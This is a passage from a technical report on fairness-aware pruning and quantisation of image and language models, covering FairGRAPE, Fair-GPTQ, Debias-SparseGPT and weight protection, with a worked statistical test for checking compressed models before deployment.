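FairGRAPE was more accurate on average and spread the losses more evenly, although accuracy on Middle Eastern faces still fell by almost 18 points. In the last row, the method used as its groups seven clusters of similar photographs that an algorithm had found. This kept most of the benefit without using race labels for pruning.

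The gains are much smaller where pruning does little harm. When Lin and colleagues pruned a network to 50% sparsity on photographs of people in 103 categories, FairGRAPE scored 51.12% and plain magnitude pruning 51.11%, and the gap between men and women was almost the same for both methods.

FairGRAPE also needs far more training than a method that prunes once. To reach 90% sparsity on CelebA, it went through 22 rounds of pruning, each followed by five passes through the training data. Lin and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of the group scores from that of the extra training by keeping the 22 rounds but dropping the scores. Accuracy fell from 90.90% to 89.31%, and the spread of losses rose from 0.11 to 0.31. But the accuracies without group scores are identical to those of a rival method that resets the weights after each round, so the two versions compared may differ in more than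 the scores.

Simply using more data from minority groups to decide what to prune did not work. When Lin and colleagues calculated the scores for SNIP and another pruning method from only non-white faces, the losses became more uneven for both methods.

### Learning the mask and the weights together

The best mask depends on how the remaining weights adapt to it, so Dai and colleagues learn both at once. Their bi-level method looks for the mask m that minimises the loss of a network with weights m ⊙ θ*(m). The inner problem defines θ*(m) as the best weights for that mask, subject to

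|accuracy on group 1 − accuracy on group 2| ≤ τ

where τ is the largest gap the engineer will accept. Accuracy jumps whenever an answer changes, so gradients can't be used on it directly. The method replaces it with a smooth approximation, lets the entries of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, and alternates between updating the weights and updating the mask.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on two collections of face photographs, with gender as the group. When predicting blond hair at 80% sparsity, the method was 6% more accurate than the ordinary methods and had a smaller gap between genders. FairGRAPE kept the gap small only at low sparsity. Dai and colleagues' method also needed about 94% fewer training iterations than pruning first and then retraining for fairness, though each iteration may take longer. Removing the fairness term from the mask update made both accuracy and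 fairness worse, which supports learning the two together.

Equal accuracy is a poor goal for this task. Only about 2% of the men in CelebA's training photographs are blond, so a network that never labelled a man blond would still be about 98% accurate on men. A constraint on accuracy therefore barely protects blond men, the group that the networks in Hooker and colleagues' study missed most often even before compression.

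### GPTQ and pairs of sentences

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so the remedies for these models change the compression step itself. GPTQ, a popular method for quantising language models to 4 bits, minimises the usual layer-by-layer error on the calibration text,

‖WX − W′X‖²

where W and W′ are the layer's original and 4-bit weights and X its inputs. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. After rounding weight w_q, it changes the others in the same row by

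−(w_q − rounded w_q) / [H⁻¹]_qq × H⁻¹e_q

Here H = 2XXᵀ records which inputs tend to be active together, and e_q picks out the rounded weight.

Suppose two weights are 0.33 and 0.44, the grid step is 0.1, and the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text. Simple rounding gives 0.3 and 0.4, so the output for inputs (1, 1) falls from 0.77 to 0.70. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.03 to the second, which becomes 0.47 and rounds to 0.5. The output is then 0.80, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.07. For inputs (0, 1), which never occurred in the calibration text, GPTQ has the larger error, 0.06 compared with 0.04 for simple rounding.

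Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, calibrate on pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "he is good at maths" and "she is good at maths". If X₀ and X₁ are the inputs from the stereotyped and the reversed versions, the new objective is

‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms come from GPTQ. The third penalises differences between the compressed layer's responses to the two versions, and α sets the penalty's strength.

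*Debias-SparseGPT* (September 2026), by some of the same researchers, adapts a pruning method that compensates for errors in the same way. Its extra term is ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖², where Ŵ is the pruned weights. This penalises any increase or decrease in the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences. The table compares the two extra terms for a single-output layer whose output originally differed by 2 between the sentences.

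| Difference after compression | Fair-GPTQ's term (α = 0.1) | Debias-SparseGPT's term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 (unchanged) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

Fair-GPTQ is designed to make the compressed model less biased than the original, while Debias-SparseGPT is meant to keep pruning from changing how the model treats the two versions.

### What the paired-text methods gain and cost

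Both papers rely mainly on UnQover, a set of ambiguous questions to which the right answer is always that the text doesn't contain the information. The table shows results for Fair-GPTQ at 4 bits. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage.

| Model | UnQover: original / GPTQ / Fair-GPTQ | HellaSwag: GPTQ / Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 24.9% / 27.6% / 26.7% | 60.3% / 58.7% |
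| OPT-6.7B | 34.6% / 32.1% / 36.3% | 49.8% / 46.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 66.7% / 70.1% / 77.8% | 56.4% / 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.1% / 14.0% / 26.7% | 57.3% / 57.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.6% / 33.3% / 58.9% | 62.3% / 60.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.1% / 71.7% / 73.6% | 56.6% / 55.5% |

UnQover accuracy rose in five of the six models, while HellaSwag scores fell by 0.3 to 3.4 points. Perplexity also rose, by as much as 22% for OPT-6.7B. But a model that answered "not stated" to every question would score 100% on UnQover, so the test can't detect whether a model withholds answers too often, a problem Paxton and colleagues found. When Proskurina and colleagues gave OPT-6.7B questions with enough information to answer, its bias score fell for nationality, gender and religion but rose for disability and race.

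The strength of the penalty needs careful tuning. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, α = 0.25 raised UnQover accuracy to 75.5%, but α = 0.5 brought it back down to 39.5% and cut HellaSwag accuracy to 54.8%. A layer needs some of the difference between "he" and "she" to distinguish the people in a text, which may be why a strong penalty does damage. Applying the method only to the lowest tenth of the layers raised accuracy on questions about religion by 2 points but lowered it by 14 points on race and 12 on nationality.

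Debias-SparseGPT's results depend on the pruning pattern. With one weight in four removed, UnQover accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 60.5%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary SparseGPT, and its general knowledge score was also slightly higher. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gain was 3.8 points. Under the 2:4 pattern, which removes two weights in every four, Qwen's UnQover accuracy fell from 73.2% before pruning to 24.9% with the bias term and 28.5% without it.

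The calibration text caused most of that collapse. Both methods used StereoSet sentence pairs, which contain only about 4,000 distinct tokens. Adding 256 ordinary conversations raised the accuracy of standard SparseGPT by 14 points, to 42.5%, and the version with the bias term reached 47.3%. Widening the calibration text is therefore a sensible first step when pruning this heavily.

Other researchers look for the parts of a language model that contribute to bias. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* studies how individual attention heads affect fairness and performance, and uses the results to decide which heads to prune. *Fairness Pruning* uses paired prompts to find neurons that react to demographic attributes, in models of up to 3 billion weights. Its experiments so far concentrate on locating these neurons.

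### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues (January 2026) leave selected weights unrounded. They score each weight by

I_fair − β × I_general

where both terms are average squared gradients. The first uses the difference between the model's losses on a stereotyped and a reversed ending to the same sentence, and the second uses its loss on Wikipedia text. They add a similar score for safety, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantise the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

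The average is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the record of which weights use 16 bits and which use 4. A model with 8 billion weights would take up 11.2 GB, compared with 8 GB if every weight used 8 bits and 4 GB if every weight used 4. The scores in the table measure how well the models rank toxic comments above harmless ones when the comments mention particular identities. Random ranking would score about 0.5.

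| Version | Average bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 0.739 | 0.487 |
| FP8 | 8 | 0.739 | 0.469 |
| LLM.int8() | about 8 | 0.737 | 0.483 |
| AWQ | 4 | 0.732 | 0.412 |
| AWQ with protected weights | 11.2 | 0.743 | 0.477 |

Gemma was no better than random before compression, so its results mean little. For Llama, ordinary 4-bit quantisation lowered the score by only 0.007, and both 8-bit methods stayed within 0.002 of the original while using less memory than the protected version.

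The method is more convincing when it protects fewer weights. With 20% of weights kept at 16 bits, the average is 6.4 bits per weight, and Llama still scored 0.743. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test was 2.7 points lower than the original model's, compared with 0.8 points lower when 60% were protected. On an instruction-following test, protection did not lower scores for Llama and Gemma compared with plain AWQ, but it lowered Qwen's by 1.5 points.

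### Group labels, benchmarks and unfamiliar data

Most of the image methods require data on who belongs to which group, which many organisations don't record and some may not be allowed to. FairGRAPE's clusters partly solve this problem, at least for pruning. The language methods use sentence pairs instead of records about people, but someone still has to choose which groups and stereotypes the pairs cover.

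Calibrating on stereotype pairs might also improve only a model's scores on stereotype tests. Proskurina and colleagues offer some evidence against this. When they paired unrelated sentences, bias did not fall and performance dropped further, so the effect depends on the contrast between groups. When they calibrated Qwen 2.5 on the CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs, its accuracy on UnQover, which uses a different format, was 7.3 points higher than with GPTQ on the same text. The improvement on CrowS-Pairs is much weaker evidence because the model had been calibrated on those same sentences. All of these tests cover well-known stereotypes in English, and none shows that the model treats real users more equally.

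A remedy may also produce a model that behaves differently from the original. Fair-GPTQ's UnQover accuracy was above the original's in five of the six models. Debias-SparseGPT raised Llama's score from 30.1% to 60.5%, even though its objective is to preserve the original's behaviour. Preserving each layer's outputs on a few thousand sentences evidently doesn't preserve the model's answers to other questions. The change was larger still in the weight-protection study, where Llama responded safely to 15% of harmful requests in Korean before compression, 10% after ordinary 4-bit quantisation and 66% with protected weights. If protection only prevented damage, the last figure should have been between 10% and 15%.

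These changes may be welcome, but someone who approved the original model can't assume their approval covers the new one. A remedy that improves one behaviour this much could also have changed others that nobody measured.

There is very little evidence on how these methods perform under distribution shift. Tran, Lin and Dai and their colleagues tested their networks on images from the same collections they had trained on. Al Hakim and colleagues came closest to a shift test, using English data to choose weights that they then tested in other languages. Safety improved in Korean and Arabic, while the effects on stereotyping in Spanish, Dutch and Turkish were mixed.

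### A test before deployment

Whichever method an engineer uses, the compressed model needs its own test. The experiments in this report suggest the following procedure.

1. Before compressing, decide which groups and which errors matter most, and how large an increase would be unacceptable. In a screening tool, for example, the main concern may be missed cases among older patients.
2. Collect recent data from the place where the model will be used, with extra examples from small groups. Check the labels, since some apparent errors come from faults in the test.
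3. Run the original and the compressed model on the same inputs, with the same software, prompts and decision threshold. For a language model, repeat the test with several wordings, and include both questions that the text answers and questions that it doesn't.
4. For each group, report the error rates before and after, and count the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Report missed cases and false alarms separately.
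5. If the method involves retraining, give the original the same extra training and compare it too. Otherwise ordinary variation between training runs can look like an effect of compression.
6. Recalculate the explanations from the compressed model. Test whether they are faithful to it, and separately whether they agree with the original's. If people receive reasons for decisions, check how often the listed reasons change when the decision doesn't.

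The test should also resemble the task the model will be used for. *Less Is More?* (2025), for example, measures how fairly pruned language models summarise people's opinions. An organisation without group labels can have people inspect the compression-identified examples. This may reveal a pattern, but it can't give error rates by group.

### When 200 people are too few

Suppose an engineer tests 200 people from one group and gets these results.

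| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 172 | 8 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 18 |

The original made 20 errors and the compressed model made 26, so the error rate rose from 10% to 13%. As in the permutation test for language models, only the ten changed answers count. If compression were equally likely to harm or help, each of the ten would be like the toss of a coin. The exact paired test, a form of McNemar's test, asks how often ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2:

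p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 112/1,024 ≈ 0.11

A rise of 3 points is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Ignoring the pairing would make the test weaker still, with a p-value of about 0.35.

This result doesn't show that the compressed model is safe. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 6.1. If the engineer had decided beforehand that a rise of 2 points was unacceptable, the interval would still include a rise three times as large. If the model were approved unless the test found a significant difference, the engineer could make approval more likely by testing fewer people.

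With 400 people and the same proportions, 16 answers would get worse and 4 would get better, and p would be about 0.01. The engineer would need roughly 450 to 500 people from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size. Testing many groups and measures requires a correction for multiple testing, and therefore more people, which is another reason to choose the most important groups and measures in advance.

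The paired design can reduce the number of expert labels a larger test needs. The number of errors can change only where the two models' answers differ, so the engineer can run both models on unlabelled cases and ask experts to label only the disagreements. If the models disagree on 5% of cases, a test on 2,000 people from the group needs about 100 expert labels. This measures the change in the error rate, but to estimate the rate itself, the engineer would also need labels for a random sample of the remaining cases.

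### Compressing less, or starting smaller

Before adopting a special method, an engineer should compare it with the simplest alternative, using 8 bits where 4 have done harm. Eight-bit quantisation changed little in the skin-disease networks or in the average bias scores of Hua and colleagues' language models, and it needs no group labels or sentence pairs. Its main drawback is the extra memory, so special methods are easiest to justify when a device can't hold the 8-bit version. In that case, the engineer should compare them with good 4-bit methods at the same actual number of bits.

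When pruning is lighter, there is also less damage to repair. Ordinary SparseGPT at 25% sparsity lowered Qwen 2.5's UnQover accuracy by only 0.8 points, and the bias term recovered about one point. FairGRAPE's largest advantages came at 90% and 99% sparsity, levels that are hard to justify if the scattered zeros do little to speed up the model.

The benefit of training a smaller model directly is less certain. Tran and colleagues state that a pruned network performs far better than one of the same size trained from scratch with the same effort. But in Shen and colleagues' tests with new cameras, an ordinary ResNet-18 did better than a ResNet-50 pruned to the same size. Small models also perform unevenly across groups, though Lee and Lee's student model improved greatly on its worst-performing group when it learned only from a fair teacher's outputs.

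Studies of fairness-aware pruning mostly compare pruned networks with each other. They would be more useful if they also included a small dense network trained with the same fairness penalty and the same amount of computing. Without it, an engineer can't tell whether even the best group-aware pruning method is better than training a network of that size from the start.
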